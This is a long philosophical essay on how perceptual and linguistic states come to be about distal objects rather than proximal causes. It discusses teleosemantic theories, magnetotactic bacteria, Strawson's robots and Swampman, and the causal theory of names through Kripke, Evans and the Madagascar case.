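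One could imagine a similar history in which toads only ever met prey at a distance of 29 cm, so that worms of the same size always produced images of the same size. A toad with this history could have exactly the same brain as an ordinary toad today, yet its visual state wouldn't be determinately about the worm. In Schulte's theory, then, whether the state is determinately about the worm depends on variation in the past, not on the mechanism itself.

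Balthazar doesn't think this refutes Schulte's theory, because Schulte could revise it or accept the result for such unusual populations. Balthazar's main argument therefore assumes that the ancestors did live in varied conditions and use their constancy mechanisms.

### White paper and the brightest patch

The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on how much light falls on it and on what proportion it reflects, which is its reflectance. In a simplified case,

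light returned = reflectance × illumination.

A white surface that reflects 90% of the light returns 9 units under an illumination of 10 units. A dark grey surface that reflects 30% also returns 9 units under an illumination of 30 units. The eye receives only the product of reflectance and illumination, and many different pairs give the same product. To keep white things looking white, the visual system has to make a good estimate of reflectance from that product.

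Balthazar illustrates how this is possible with an early proposal about colour constancy. Two surfaces fill the field of view. Surface A is white, with a reflectance of 1, and surface B is middle grey, with a reflectance of 0.5. The visual system treats the patch that returns the most light as white and judges the other against it.

| Situation | Light falling on A and B | Light returned by A and B | How they look |
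|---|---|---|---|
| Even light | 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | A white, B middle grey |
| Light halved | 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | A white, B middle grey |
| Uneven light | 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | B white, A greyer |

When the light halves, the amounts that reach the eye from A and B also halve, so A still returns twice as much as B. A system that responds to this ratio gives the same result, which is colour constancy. The method works only if the light is even and something in view is white. In the third situation the light is uneven, and the viewer has an illusion in which the grey surface looks white.

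The visual system enters a certain state when something looks white. Every time a white surface produced that state, the light from the surface was the brightest in view, although Schulte is right that the amount of light varied. Being the brightest patch is a property of the light that reaches the eye, so it is proximal, and it meets the Breadth Requirement as well as whiteness does. The visual system therefore seems to have as much of a function to respond to the brightest patch as to whiteness.

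The choice between these two meanings affects when the viewer is wrong. In uneven light, the state that B produces is false if it means "white" but true if it means "brightest patch", because B reflects the most light. Unless something determines which it means, there is no fact about whether the viewer is having an illusion.

The toad's perception of size has a similar proximal candidate. To respond to real size, its visual system must combine the size of the image with some sign of distance, such as how the eye is focused. In the size example, the distance and the angle always satisfy

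2 × d × tan(θ/2) = 1 cm,

whether the worm is near or far. If the eye's signals stand in a matching relation every time, that relation is a single proximal property that doesn't vary with the image.

Schulte might answer that whiteness is more natural than being the brightest patch, because being the brightest depends on a comparison with other patches. Balthazar replies that Schulte links naturalness to not being disjunctive, not to being non-relational, and there is no obvious "or" in "brightest". Metaphysicians also regard some relations, such as distance in space and time, as perfectly natural.

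He then argues that, on closer inspection, colour is relational too. Many objects get their colour because electrons near the surface absorb some of the light. An electron can absorb a photon, a particle of light, only if the photon's energy equals the gap between the electron's current energy level and a vacant higher one. In Balthazar's simplified example, a material has vacant levels 2.2 and 3.0 electron volts above the occupied one, so it absorbs light of those two energies and lets the rest escape towards the viewer. Absorption therefore depends on the gap, which the electron's own energy isn't enough to determine. An electron with an energy of 2 electron volts absorbs visible light if the next vacant level is 2 electron volts higher, but not if it is 4 electron volts higher.

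Schulte could instead identify the distal property with reflectance, which seems to belong to a surface without reference to anything else. Balthazar replies that very different physical arrangements can give objects the same reflectance. In some materials electrons absorb light, while in others structures about as large as a wavelength of light make its waves reinforce or cancel one another. Similarly, one object may be fragile because its bonds are irregular and another because its molecules attract one another weakly. David Lewis, Jaegwon Kim and others think a property with such different physical bases is relatively unnatural because it amounts to a list of them. Fodor and others disagree. Balthazar concludes that there isn't enough reason to regard either version of the distal property as more natural than its proximal rival, so Schulte's theory leaves the content of perception indeterminate.

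The argument is strongest for the simple method in the example. Balthazar says that a more realistic mechanism could replace it, because scientific models of colour constancy generally estimate colours from some feature of the light or of the eye's response to it. That is true, so *some* property of the input will always go with the state, if only the property of being an input that produces it. But some of these models use all the information in the eye's receptors, along with expectations about which surfaces and kinds of light are common. The relevant inputs may then share no property that can be stated briefly, except that the system treats them as signs of white. The more complicated the mechanism, the more easily Schulte can say that whiteness is the more natural candidate.

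He would then be making content depend on the complexity of the mechanism, which is odd. An animal with a simple method for finding white flowers would see only bright patches, or nothing determinate, while one with a complicated method would see white. Saying instead that both animals respond to bright patches *in order to* find white flowers would rely on Neander's distinction between means and ends. If the nectar somehow made the petals white, that distinction would also move the content from the white of the petals to the nectar.

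### Is constancy enough for perception?

Tyler Burge gives constancy an even larger role in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), arguing that a sensory state represents something if and only if it is an exercise of a perceptual constancy mechanism. Schulte uses constancy within a function-based theory to determine which object a state represents, but Burge denies that function can explain accuracy. A quick sense that is often wrong may help an animal survive better than a slow one that is usually right, so a system can do what natural selection favoured it for and still misrepresent the world.

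Adams and Maher explain that Burge fills the gap with constancy mechanisms. The same retinal image could come from a square table seen at an angle or from a trapezium-shaped table. Constancy mechanisms follow regular principles that take the animal from an image to its most likely cause in the kind of environment where it lives, automatically and without reasoning. They produce an error when the image has an unusual cause. Burge thinks that they thereby separate the object from its effects on the perceiver's senses, which he regards as a basic way of distinguishing reality from appearance.

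This doesn't obviously avoid Balthazar's argument. A mechanism that produces "white" from the brightest patch takes the viewer from an input to its usual cause, as Burge requires. But one can still ask why the resulting state is about that cause and not about the feature of the input that led to the state.

Drawing on the philosopher John Haugeland, Adams and Maher object that constancy isn't enough for representation. They compare it with shivering, which has the function of indicating a drop in the body's core temperature. Shivering can go wrong by occurring without such a drop, but Burge wouldn't count it as a representation. The main difference is that a constancy mechanism indicates something further away, and they see no reason why distance should matter. A retinal image is as real as a table, so telling the two apart isn't telling appearance from reality.

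They also don't think variation in the image can be what matters. The outline of a cube changes as someone walks around it, while the outline of a sphere stays circular. If variation were what mattered, people could perceptually represent cubes but not spheres, which would be strange. The example is awkward for Schulte as well. If an animal has a visual state for round objects, a circular image may have been present every time a ball produced that state, and the image is a more immediate cause than the ball. This case involves ordinary objects such as balls and berries, so it is more realistic than Balthazar's far-fetched example of a population with unvarying light.

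Their second objection is that constancy is imperfect. Size-constancy mechanisms often overestimate or underestimate size in predictable ways, because the size of the image still partly influences the result. Adams and Maher therefore reject Schulte's statement, in an earlier paper, that frogs respond to the real size of objects and not to the size of retinal stimuli. This may not matter much for the stopping problem, because the toad's state needs only a rough content such as "small", and a mechanism can track that without measuring exactly.

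Adams and Maher are concerned that a constancy mechanism can't correct these errors. If someone says that a window ought to be shut, the window can't do anything about it, whereas a person who thinks "I should shut my mouth" can at least try. They argue that a system has aboutness of its own only if it can change its behaviour in response to its own inaccuracy. A constancy mechanism can't do this alone, though it might belong to a larger system that can. They give vervet monkeys, which make different alarm calls for different threats, as a possible example. There is some disputed evidence that adults punish the young for false alarms and reward them for correct ones.

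This condition would be hard for a toad to meet, and it may also assume what it is meant to explain. An adult monkey that punishes a false alarm has presumably noticed that there is no leopard. Its perception is then already about leopards and not about leopard-shaped images, and a theory still has to explain why.

Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, combines some of Burge's insights with a version of teleosemantics based on the system that produces a representation. He argues that this avoids Burge's objection that teleosemantics counts too many states as representations, and that Burge's own position may not be coherent without an appeal to function. If so, constancy helps to decide which states are perceptions, but function must determine whether they are right or wrong. The toad's visual system has the function of responding to both the image and the worm, so function provides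 a definite standard only if something settles which of the two the representation is about.

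## A bacterium, a robot and theories based on use

Neander and Schulte look for a representation's object among the things an animal's senses evolved to respond to. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, who each published their own version of teleosemantics in 1984, look instead at how the animal uses the representation. The example of a bacterium that steers by magnetism shows how much these approaches can differ.

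### Three candidates in muddy water

Some aquatic bacteria contain particles of magnetite, a magnetic iron oxide, which line the cell up with the Earth's magnetic field. According to Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria*, swimming along the inclined field lines takes the bacteria towards the mud. Frankel explains in *Magnetite and Magnetotaxis in Bacteria and Algae* that this is how they find and stay in their preferred habitat and avoid the toxic effects of oxygen.

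The method works because the field slopes. If one treats the Earth as a simple bar magnet, the field at magnetic latitude λ dips below the horizontal at an angle I, where

tan I = 2 tan λ.

At 45 degrees north, the field slopes downwards at about 63 degrees, so a bacterium that swims 10 cm north along it ends up about 9 cm deeper. At the magnetic equator, it would stay at the same depth. In the southern hemisphere, where the field slopes upwards towards the north, a north-seeking bacterium would swim to the surface.

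Suppose that the position of the magnet represents something. There are at least three candidates for its content:

1. the local magnetic field runs this way;
2. magnetic north is this way;
3. oxygen-poor water is this way.

In a northern pond all three are normally true together. They come apart if someone holds a bar magnet nearby and draws the bacteria up to the surface, where the oxygen kills them. The local field then runs upwards, but neither north nor oxygen-poor water lies in that direction. (Philosophers usually describe the destination as oxygen-free, but many of these bacteria use some oxygen and do best at the boundary between water that has it and water that doesn't.)

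*PHL471*, a set of lecture notes on Millikan's paper "Biosemantics", points out that a cow helps to cause the thought "there's a cow", but a lack of oxygen in the mud doesn't turn the bacterium's magnet. If content has to be a cause, the magnet's position can only be about the magnetic field or whatever produces it, and the notes raise the question of what use representing either would be to a bacterium. Dretske's theory allows the oxygen-free water as a candidate, though, because for him a state can indicate something that doesn't cause it, as long as the connection is reliable.

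But Dretske concluded in 1986 that nothing makes the oxygen-poor water, rather than the local magnetic field, the content. Natural selection favoured magnets that indicate oxygen-poor water, and they do that by indicating the field, so they seem to have both functions. Whether the bar magnet makes the bacterium misrepresent its surroundings depends on which function one chooses. Dretske's remedy was to require the ability to learn new cues, which the kangaroo rat has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories reports that by 1988 he required learning only for the kind of content that explains behaviour. That reopens the question of how a state that an animal has from birth could be about anything distant.

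### What the consumer needs

Millikan's answer starts from the consumer, the part of a system that uses a representation to guide what happens next. In the bacterium, this is whatever turns the magnet's alignment into movement. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes the producer and consumer of a representation as having evolved together. For Millikan, the content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to perform its function in the normal way. "Normal" here means the way consumers of this kind succeeded on the past occasions that explain why natural selection preserved them, regardless of what usually happens.

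The bacterium's consumer has the function of getting it to oxygen-poor water. Comparing a few situations shows which candidate its success depends on.

| Situation | The field runs this way | North is this way | Oxygen-poor water is this way | Swimming this way succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A northern pond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same pond with a bar magnet above it | Yes | No | No | No |
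| A southern pond, after someone moves the bacterium there | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A northern pond, with a faulty magnet that happens to point at the mud | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the water is present every time the bacterium succeeds, so on Millikan's theory the state is about the water. A bacterium that follows a bar magnet to the surface is therefore in error.

The same reasoning excludes the retinal image in the toad's case. A retinal image doesn't feed a toad. One might object that it still helps, because a toad can't catch a worm that it can't detect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that proximal causes could return to the content in this way. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, answers that we should hold the representation fixed and ask what else the consumer needed. Light and images matter only because they help to produce the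 representation. Once it has occurred and the toad snaps, getting fed depends on whether there is a worm:

P(fed | representation, worm, image) = P(fed | representation, worm).

When the question is what makes an action succeed, the worm screens off the retinal image, whereas the image screened off the cow when the question was what makes a thought probable. The worm also screens off the last group of neurons before the representation, which Dretske and Fodor had trouble excluding, and its own parents, since a worm without parents would be just as nourishing. If a consumer does need something at the retina, as a reflex that protects the eye from bright light does, the theory correctly allows the content to be proximal. I think this theory is the best answer so far to the stopping problem for simple animals.

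### How far the condition reaches

The theory's weakness is that success depends on many things. Every successful snap required gravity and oxygen. A frog that eats an infected fly may die, and so may one that stops to eat while a crow is nearby. Critics argue that, on this theory, the frog's state should mean something like "food that isn't infected, with no crow about".

Millikan can exclude gravity and oxygen because she requires the content to be something that normally varies with the representation. She also counts only what appears in the least detailed explanation of the consumer's past success. Artiga doubts that these requirements are enough. He uses the example of a dragonfly, which catches its prey 95% of the time with the help of neurons that respond to small moving targets. If we assume for simplicity that it eats only mosquitoes, its motor system did its job partly because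 the mosquito was small, partly because it was nutritious and partly because it was free of poison. Artiga concludes that Millikan can solve the horizontal problem but not the vertical one, because the remaining candidates are all properties of the same insect.

The condition can also go too far by including things separate from the fly, such as crows. Papineau (2016) offers a way to limit this in *Teleosemantics*. In his general form of the theory, a representation R leads to behaviour B, and the consumer's purpose is some end E. R then represents C, the condition that ensures B will bring about E. The end needn't be survival. The heart's specific job is to pump blood, and it has done that job even if faulty lungs leave the blood with too little oxygen. Similarly, someone's thirst has done its job once she has drunk some water, even if a stomach illness means that the water does her no good.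 So the state that guides what she drinks represents water, not water that will keep her alive.

By this reasoning, the prey-catching system has succeeded once the fly is in the frog's stomach, so neither the infection nor the crow belongs in the content. But the result depends on where one draws the boundary of a component, and biologists can divide a frog into components in more than one way. If the consumer is only the mechanism that shoots out the tongue, it succeeds when the tongue comes out, with or without a fly. The outcome that counts as success has to be far enough along the chain to involve the fly but not so far that it involves the crow.

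Paul Pietroski's example of the kimu involves a larger gap between a state's cause and its supposed meaning. The kimu are imaginary creatures, all colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Pietroski says that the brain state means "red". Millikan accepts that on her theory it means there are fewer snorf in the direction of the red thing, even if no living kimu has ever met one. Pietroski replies that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would happily walk towards it.

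The flag does to the kimu what the bar magnet does to the bacterium. In both cases an organism responds to one thing and benefits from another, which doesn't cause its internal state, so it is awkward to say that the bacterium's state is about oxygen-poor water but the kimu's is about red. One possible reason for the difference is that the kimu enjoy red and would presumably keep looking for it even if they found out about the snorf. The bacterium has no such preference for magnetic fields. Neander and Schulte conclude more generally that theories of this kind conflict with mainstream accounts of vision, in which the brain represents the visible surface of a thing before any hidden property.

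### False alarms and feedback

Because consumers determine the content, a representation can be false most of the time. Papineau's example is the vervet monkey's alarm call for eagles, which makes other monkeys look up. He supposes that clouds and aeroplanes set off nearly all of these calls. To add some figures, suppose that eagles cause 5 calls in 100, that the effort of looking up is a loss of 1 unit, and that ignoring a real eagle is a loss of 1,000. Ignoring a call then leads to an average loss of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units, so monkeys do better to look up every time. The call still means "eagle", because looking up is useful only when there is an eagle. On a theory that based content on the best correlation, the call would more likely mean "cloud".

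A lucky success doesn't make a representation true either. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. Papineau says its belief was false and didn't do its own job, which was to match the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

This applies naturally to the person at the gate. She wants to keep the cows in, and shutting the gate will do that only if there are cows in the field. Her belief is therefore about cows, not retinal images. But the content of the belief then depends on the content of the desire. On Papineau's account, a desire is for whatever effect it was selected to produce, and evolution is unlikely to have selected a desire to keep cows behind a gate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wanting to dance around a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns, a desire that probably nobody has ever had. Papineau can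 say that people build new desires out of concepts they already have, but then he needs to explain how the concept of a cow came to be about cows.

Learning is the obvious source of functions. In Dretske's account, as Stephen Stich summarises it, conditioning links an internal state to a movement because the state indicates something, and indicating that thing becomes the state's function. Nicholas Shea has developed the idea further, calling the outcomes that matter task functions. An outcome is a task function if the system achieves it in a range of circumstances and if its good past consequences help explain why the system still achieves it. The explanation may be that natural selection favoured the outcome, that the system learned it from feedback, or just that it helped the organism survive. Deliberate design can also give something a task function.

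Shea then asks which of a state's correlations explains the success most directly. Certain cells in a rat's brain fire when the rat is in a particular place, which helps it find its way to food. The firing also correlates with what the rat has just seen and smelled, often more strongly. But those correlations explain the rat's success only because the sights and smells go with the place, so the cells represent the place. Unlike Millikan and Papineau, Shea doesn't need to identify a single consumer, which helps when many areas of the brain use the same signal.

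### The robot that collects pyramids

Strawson thinks none of this can give a state an object if there is no experience. He imagines a robot that travels around a room full of coloured shapes, picks up only the purple pyramids and drops them in a box, which renews its energy supply. He describes five versions of the robot, none of which has experience. The last column of the table applies Shea's account to them.

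| Robot | Origin | Possible source of a function |
|---|---|---|
| R1, or "Luke" | People built it and programmed it for the task | Its designers |
| R2 | People built it, but a freak burst of radiation programmed it | Keeping itself going |
| R3 | People programmed it to learn the task | Its designers and its own learning |
| R4, or "Fluke" | A cosmic accident produced a duplicate of R1 | Keeping itself going |
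| R5 | A cosmic accident produced a duplicate of R3 | Its own learning and keeping itself going |

Luke's states might get their aboutness from his designers, as a road sign does. The other robots make that answer less convincing, because they do the same job as Luke, although no designer thought about what Fluke or R5 was for. One could conclude that the robots' states are about pyramids in their own right. Strawson replies that the robots' behaviour fits other objects equally well, so their states could be about the inputs to the central control system, or about whatever happened 50 milliseconds before those inputs.

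To support this, Strawson imagines someone training a robot in a computer simulation until it reliably enters a different internal state for each of three objects: purple pyramids, which it collects, red spheres, which it avoids, and blue cubes, which it ignores. The state for pyramids is its P-state. There are no real pyramids in the simulation, so P-states aren't about real pyramids. The trainer then moves the robot to a real room that matches the simulated one exactly. Strawson says that if the move makes its P-states about the pyramids in any sense, they are equally about its inputs in that sense. The robot also gets nothing wrong before or after the move.

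The argument has to be that the real room supplies a complete new chain of causes, and nothing selects the pyramid from among them. It can't rest only on the fact that the move changes nothing inside the robot, because Lucy and Louis are also the same on the inside, and Strawson holds that only Lucy is thinking about Mandy.

A theory based on use offers a way to select the pyramid as what the robot's P-state is about. If the room contains a perfect hologram of a pyramid, the robot receives the usual inputs and enters its P-state, but its gripper closes on air and it gains no energy. If a pyramid is there and a faulty camera sends unusual inputs that happen to produce the P-state, the robot picks up the pyramid and recharges. Its success depends on the pyramid and not on the inputs, as the toad's depends on the worm. If the robot has the function of recharging itself, its states aren't equally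 about everything in the causal chain.

The robot's training complicates this, because the robot acquired its habits without any real pyramids. In 1981 Hilary Putnam imagined a brain that has always been in a vat, with a computer supplying all its experiences. He argued that its word "tree" wouldn't refer to real trees, but might refer to whatever in the computer's program regularly produces its experiences as of trees. David Chalmers similarly argues that people who have spent their whole lives in a simulation have mostly true beliefs, because what they call tables are digital objects. Neither philosopher was defending the claim that robots without experience can represent things, so Strawson could accept what they say about people. But their idea shows where to look for a distal object inside a simulation.

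The simulation would contain a record of each pyramid's shape, colour and position. The software would use the record to draw what the robot sees and to work out what happens when the robot closes its gripper. If a glitch made the software draw a pyramid that had no record, the gripper would close on nothing. So even in a simulation, the robot's success depends on something beyond its inputs, and its P-states could be about the records.

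When the robot reaches the real room, its P-states could be interpreted in several ways. They might still be about records in a computer, in which case the robot is wrong about the room although it collects pyramids perfectly well. They might always have been about something the records and the real pyramids share, such as being collectable for energy. Or they might come to be about real pyramids after enough successful collecting, with no exact moment when this happens. Strawson could fairly say that nothing in the story decides between these interpretations. But none of them makes the inputs as good a candidate as the pyramid for what the P-states are about, and the first implies that the robot does get something wrong.

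### A duplicate without a history

Strawson also objects that teleological theories treat chance duplicates unfairly. Suppose a cosmic accident produces an exact copy of him, or of a frog. If content requires a history of natural selection, the copy can't think about or perceive anything, however long it lives. Philosophers usually discuss this using Donald Davidson's 1987 example of Swampman, a perfect copy of Davidson created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp.

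Shea accepts that Swampman's states represent nothing when he is created, because nothing has yet counted as success or failure for him. This is counterintuitive, but defenders of teleosemantics usually aim to describe what content is, not what people would say about it. Similarly, people could recognise water long before anyone knew it was H₂O, and they might have been wrong about an imaginary liquid that only looked like it.

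The claim that the copy *never* has thoughts is harder to defend, because it follows only if natural selection is the sole source of functions. Swampman will soon burn his hand, find his way to a kitchen and learn some names, and on Dretske's and Shea's accounts each of these can begin to give his states functions. The same is true of R5. Even Fluke, which doesn't learn, may acquire functions on Shea's account if collecting pyramids is part of the reason it is still running years later.

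Strawson's own view also limits what the copy can think about. The copy has never had any contact with Mandy, so it can't think about her any more than Louis can, and the same goes for everyone the original Strawson has ever known. The two views differ mainly about the copy's first few minutes. On Strawson's view, the copy can see a tree as soon as it opens its eyes, because it takes its experience to be of a physical thing over there, whereas on Shea's view it can't do this until later.

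Many people share Strawson's intuition about the tree. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* suggests that the intuition may depend on something other than experience. Even people who think that Swampman would have thoughts on Earth are inclined to say that he would have few or none if he appeared somewhere with no oxygen and with light too chaotic to carry useful information about his surroundings. If they are right, whether he has thoughts depends partly on how well his abilities fit his surroundings, and a robot's abilities can fit its surroundings too.

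### The Pure Observer

Strawson's Pure Observer is a conscious, intelligent being incapable of adaptive behaviour. It might watch the weather, form beliefs about it and realise that some of them were mistaken, without any of this affecting its wellbeing. Strawson thinks this example refutes theories that tie content to survival. He anticipates the objection that no natural being is like this, and answers that a physical theory of intentionality has to cover every physically possible case, not just the products of evolution.

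A defender of teleosemantics can say that use doesn't have to be outward behaviour. For Papineau, one part of the visual system can be the consumer of another, as when a mechanism that represents whole objects uses the output of one that detects edges. The Observer might likewise use its perceptions to make forecasts, and adjust its methods when the forecasts fail. Such learning could give its states functions unrelated to survival.

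However, this reply brings back the stopping problem. When the toad misses, it goes hungry whatever its retina was doing, but the Observer can check a forecast of rain only against what it later sees and hears. If the expected inputs arrive without rain, its learning process registers no failure, so success seems to require only the inputs. Every part of the Observer uses the output of some other part, and no part has to deal with the rain itself. A theory based on use would have to say that the Observer's states are about its own inputs, or that it is unsettled what they are about. On such a theory, the states of an Observer that came into existence by chance and never learned anything would have no content.

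The defender could accept these results and deny that the Observer can really think about the weather, but that is a lot to deny about a being that might have the same experiences as a person watching the rain. It is more plausible that use isn't the only source of content. The Observer would show that a state can be about something without having any use. Strawson set out to prove that a state needs experience to be about something, but the Observer wouldn't show this because it is conscious by stipulation.

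### Living without a unique object

Strawson says that either experience gives thoughts their objects, or Daniel Dennett is right that talk of what a state is about is only a convenient way of predicting behaviour. Dennett says we take the intentional stance towards something when we predict what it will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Suppose that someone agrees to meet a colleague in a café in Canberra at 10 a.m. in three months' time. They can predict fairly reliably where she will be by assuming that she believes they have an appointment and wants to keep it. Nobody could work this out by following every signal in her nervous system.

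Beliefs about the café are more useful for predicting the colleague's behaviour than beliefs about retinal images, because countless different images could lead her to the same table. So Dennett's approach also tends to favour distal objects, though it leaves some cases unsettled, such as his drinks machine in Panama. The pattern in the colleague's behaviour exists whether or not anyone notices it, and so does the fact that one can predict her in this way, so not everything is a matter of convenience. Strawson leaves this out when he summarises Dennett as holding that there is really no such thing as intentionality.

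Frances Egan applies a related idea to cognitive science. On her view, a computational theory of vision describes real structures in the brain and the mathematical function they compute. When a scientist adds that a structure represents an edge, "edge" is a gloss that connects the mathematics to the question of how the animal sees its surroundings. Someone studying how the frog feeds may prefer the gloss "fly", while someone studying its retina may prefer "small dark spot". Neither has to show that the frog's brain stands in some special relation to the thing their gloss names. The stopping problem then becomes the question of which description is most useful for a given explanation.

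Egan's view is attractive for the early stages of vision, but it can't be true of all thought. A gloss gets its meaning from the scientist's own thoughts, so those thoughts must get their objects in some other way. Strawson makes a similar point about his own case, saying that he knows his conscious thoughts are about particular things as surely as he knows that he exists, whether or not anyone is trying to predict his behaviour. That is a good reason not to extend Egan's view to the person at the gate, but it is no reason to think that her thought is about the cow because of her experience. She can be certain what she is thinking about without knowing why her thought is about it.

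There also seem to be positions between the two that Strawson allows. Millikan, Papineau and Shea all hold that there are facts about what a state represents, and that these depend on history and use. Papineau explicitly rejects the idea that conscious states represent because they are conscious. Strawson considers biological theories superficial because they would also apply to embryos and single cells, and because the behaviour that people find purposeful is not a deep natural category. But hearts are not a deep natural category either, and there are still facts about what they do. If some cells turn out to contain representations, that would be a surprising fact about cells, but it wouldn't make the bacterium's state about everything in its causal chain.

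Someone could also accept that these theories have all failed so far. In the discussion of Gualtiero's post, one commenter is inclined to agree but adds that philosophical theories fail so often that this project isn't doing especially badly. Strawson's choice is forced only if every theory of this kind fails in principle. He argues for this mainly by claiming that no state without experience has a determinate object. But he claims only that experience makes an object determinate enough to make sense of error, not determinate in every respect. By that standard, the bacterium that follows a bar magnet up to the surface is a serious counterexample. It may be unsettled whether its state is about a lack of oxygen or about safety more generally, but the state is false on either reading.

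## The name Madagascar and causal chains in public language

A name can let people talk and think about something they have never perceived. Lucy, for example, might know of Mandy the moose only from a book. The causal chain from Mandy to Lucy's thought would run through an author, a printer and perhaps several people who told the author about Mandy. Theories based on use give little help here, because the toad's success depends on whether there is a worm, but Lucy may never do anything whose success depends on Mandy. Philosophers of language have a well-known account of how names refer through such long chains, and it faces the stopping problem at both ends of the chain.

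### Kripke's chain of speakers

Saul Kripke gave the account in 1970, in lectures that became the book *Naming and Necessity*. He was arguing against description theories, on which a name refers to whatever fits the description that speakers associate with it. In *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, Devitt (2021) regards speakers' ignorance and error as the strongest objection to these theories. Most people who use the names "Cicero" and "Feynman" can't give a description that fits nobody else. Other people have a description that fits the wrong person. Many know the mathematician Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms about numbers, which Dedekind actually discovered, but they are still talking about Peano when they use his name.

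On Kripke's alternative, a name starts with a "baptism", in which someone names a thing by pointing it out or describing it. Other people then pick up the name and pass it on, and each new speaker must intend, when she learns it, to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, quotes Kripke's example of a man who fails this condition because he hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark. Devitt points out that Kripke requires the intention only at the moment of learning. Years later, a speaker may have forgotten who taught her the name, or even that anyone did.

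When Lucy reads about Mandy, the printed name is a more recent cause of her thought than the moose is. Kripke's condition explains why she isn't thinking about the printed name. She intends to use "Mandy" for what the author used it for, and the author used it for a moose. If R(n) is what the nth speaker refers to, then

R(n) = R(n − 1) = … = R(0),

where R(0) is whatever the first speaker named. This differs from Dretske's xerox principle, on which a signal carries information about every earlier link. Here each speaker passes on a single referent without becoming one.

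This answers the question at Lucy's end of the chain, but it relies on intentions that are already about something. Segal (2002), in *Intentionality*, therefore calls the links "causal-intentional". A theory of words can accept this, because words can get their meaning from people's thoughts, and Kripke said that he was offering only a picture of how names refer. Devitt hopes to go further and explain reference in naturalistic terms. He prefers a less intellectual account of how people borrow names, on which Lucy needs only an ability with the right sort of causal history. But that history includes the author's words as well as the moose, so the less the account relies on Lucy's intentions, the more it has to explain by what counts as "the right sort" of history.

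David Lewis and others tried to put the whole chain into a description. On this view, called causal descriptivism, Lucy associates "Mandy" with "the thing that stands in relation R to my use of this name", where R is whatever relation the causal theory says determines reference. Devitt objects that ordinary speakers would have to know what R is, although even causal theorists can't be confident they have found it. He also argues that if Mandy stands in R to Lucy's use of the name, R is enough to explain the reference and the description is unnecessary. Both objections seem right, and the view wouldn't solve the stopping problem anyway, because if R were simply causation, Lucy's description would fit the printer as well as the moose.

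### How Madagascar moved

In 1973, Gareth Evans argued that an unbroken chain of speakers doesn't always settle what a name refers to. "Madagascar", or an earlier form of it, once named part of the African mainland. According to Evans's source, an 1898 book on place names, Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors and transferred the name to the island. Polo presumably meant to use the name as the sailors did, and later speakers meant to use it as he did. By Kripke's rule, everyone who says "Madagascar" today should be talking about the mainland.

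Burgess, in *Madagascar revisited* (2014), dates the decisive change to the 16th century, long after Polo. Michaelson explains that European mapmakers who relied on Polo's *Travels* drew a large island off the east coast of Africa and labelled it "Madagascar". The Portuguese captain Diogo Dias reached the actual island in about 1500, after a storm or current took him off course. He and his crew first called it Saint Lawrence, but Michaelson supposes for simplicity that they looked at their maps and called it Madagascar at once.

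Kripke replied to the example in an addendum to his lectures, suggesting that speakers' present intention to refer to an island overrides the distant link to the original usage. This is plausible, but it relies on that intention to determine what the name refers to, so we now need to know what makes it an intention to refer to that island and not another.

Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. The information needn't be true. If people believed that Madagascar was much larger than it is because a sailor had misjudged the length of its coast, the island would still be the source of their belief. Once most of what people associated with "Madagascar" came from the island, the name referred to the island, whatever anyone had intended.

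Dominance requires some way of weighing information. Suppose speakers associate six pieces of information with the name, all from the mainland, and each voyage to the island adds two more. If every piece counts equally, the island becomes the dominant source after the fourth voyage. If first-hand information counts double, two voyages are enough. Michaelson complains that Evans's theory needs a complex voting scheme of this sort, and the example gives no basis for choosing the correct weights.

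Evans's proposal doesn't solve the stopping problem, because the word "source" could apply to many causes in the chain. If everything a merchant in Lisbon knew about the island came from one map, the map is a source of all his information, and so is the light by which the mapmaker's informants saw the coast. Evans means the place that the information originally came from, but the causes of the island's coastline lie still further back. His proposal helps to choose between the island and the mainland, which lie at the ends of two different chains, but it doesn't explain why either chain ends at a piece of land. Yang (2017), in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*, likewise argues that treating the dominant source as the referent gives unintuitive results, partly because it is unclear under what description the thing counts as the source.

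Devitt keeps more of Kripke's account by allowing a name to have many points of contact with the world. When Dias looked at the island and said "Madagascar", his experience of the island and his old use of the name both contributed to what he said. Enough uses of this kind change what the name refers to. Michaelson objects that Dias's crew might then have spent months on the island making false statements about the mainland whenever they said "Madagascar". He also thinks Devitt's theory needs a voting scheme as much as Evans's does.

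Michaelson himself proposes that people can baptise something by accident, and that later events help determine whether they have. Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on *Heebie Jeebies* was the first scat music partly because other musicians took up the style. Similarly, Dias's mistake counts as a baptism because people went on using "Madagascar" to coordinate their thoughts and actions about the island. If everyone had corrected him the following week, his mistake would not have counted as a baptism.

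McKinsey (1978) suggests in *Names and Intentionality* that the change could have happened much earlier. Polo may have cared more about talking about the island than about agreeing with the sailors, and if so, his first uses of "Madagascar" could have referred to it. Michaelson doubts that Polo could have had such an intention. Neither Polo nor anyone he spoke to had seen the island, and "a large island off the east coast of Africa" fits several places.

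| Account | What determines the reference | When "Madagascar" comes to name the island |
|---|---|---|
| Kripke's original picture | The baptism, and each speaker's intention to preserve the reference | Never |
| Evans | The dominant source of associated information | When most of the information comes from the island |
| Devitt | Repeated perceptual contact between speakers and the thing | After enough people have used the name while looking at the island |
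| Michaelson | Later practice, which can turn a mistake into a baptism | Probably when Dias's crew first use it for the island, though the old use may continue alongside |
| McKinsey | The speaker's primary intention | Possibly in Polo's own first uses |

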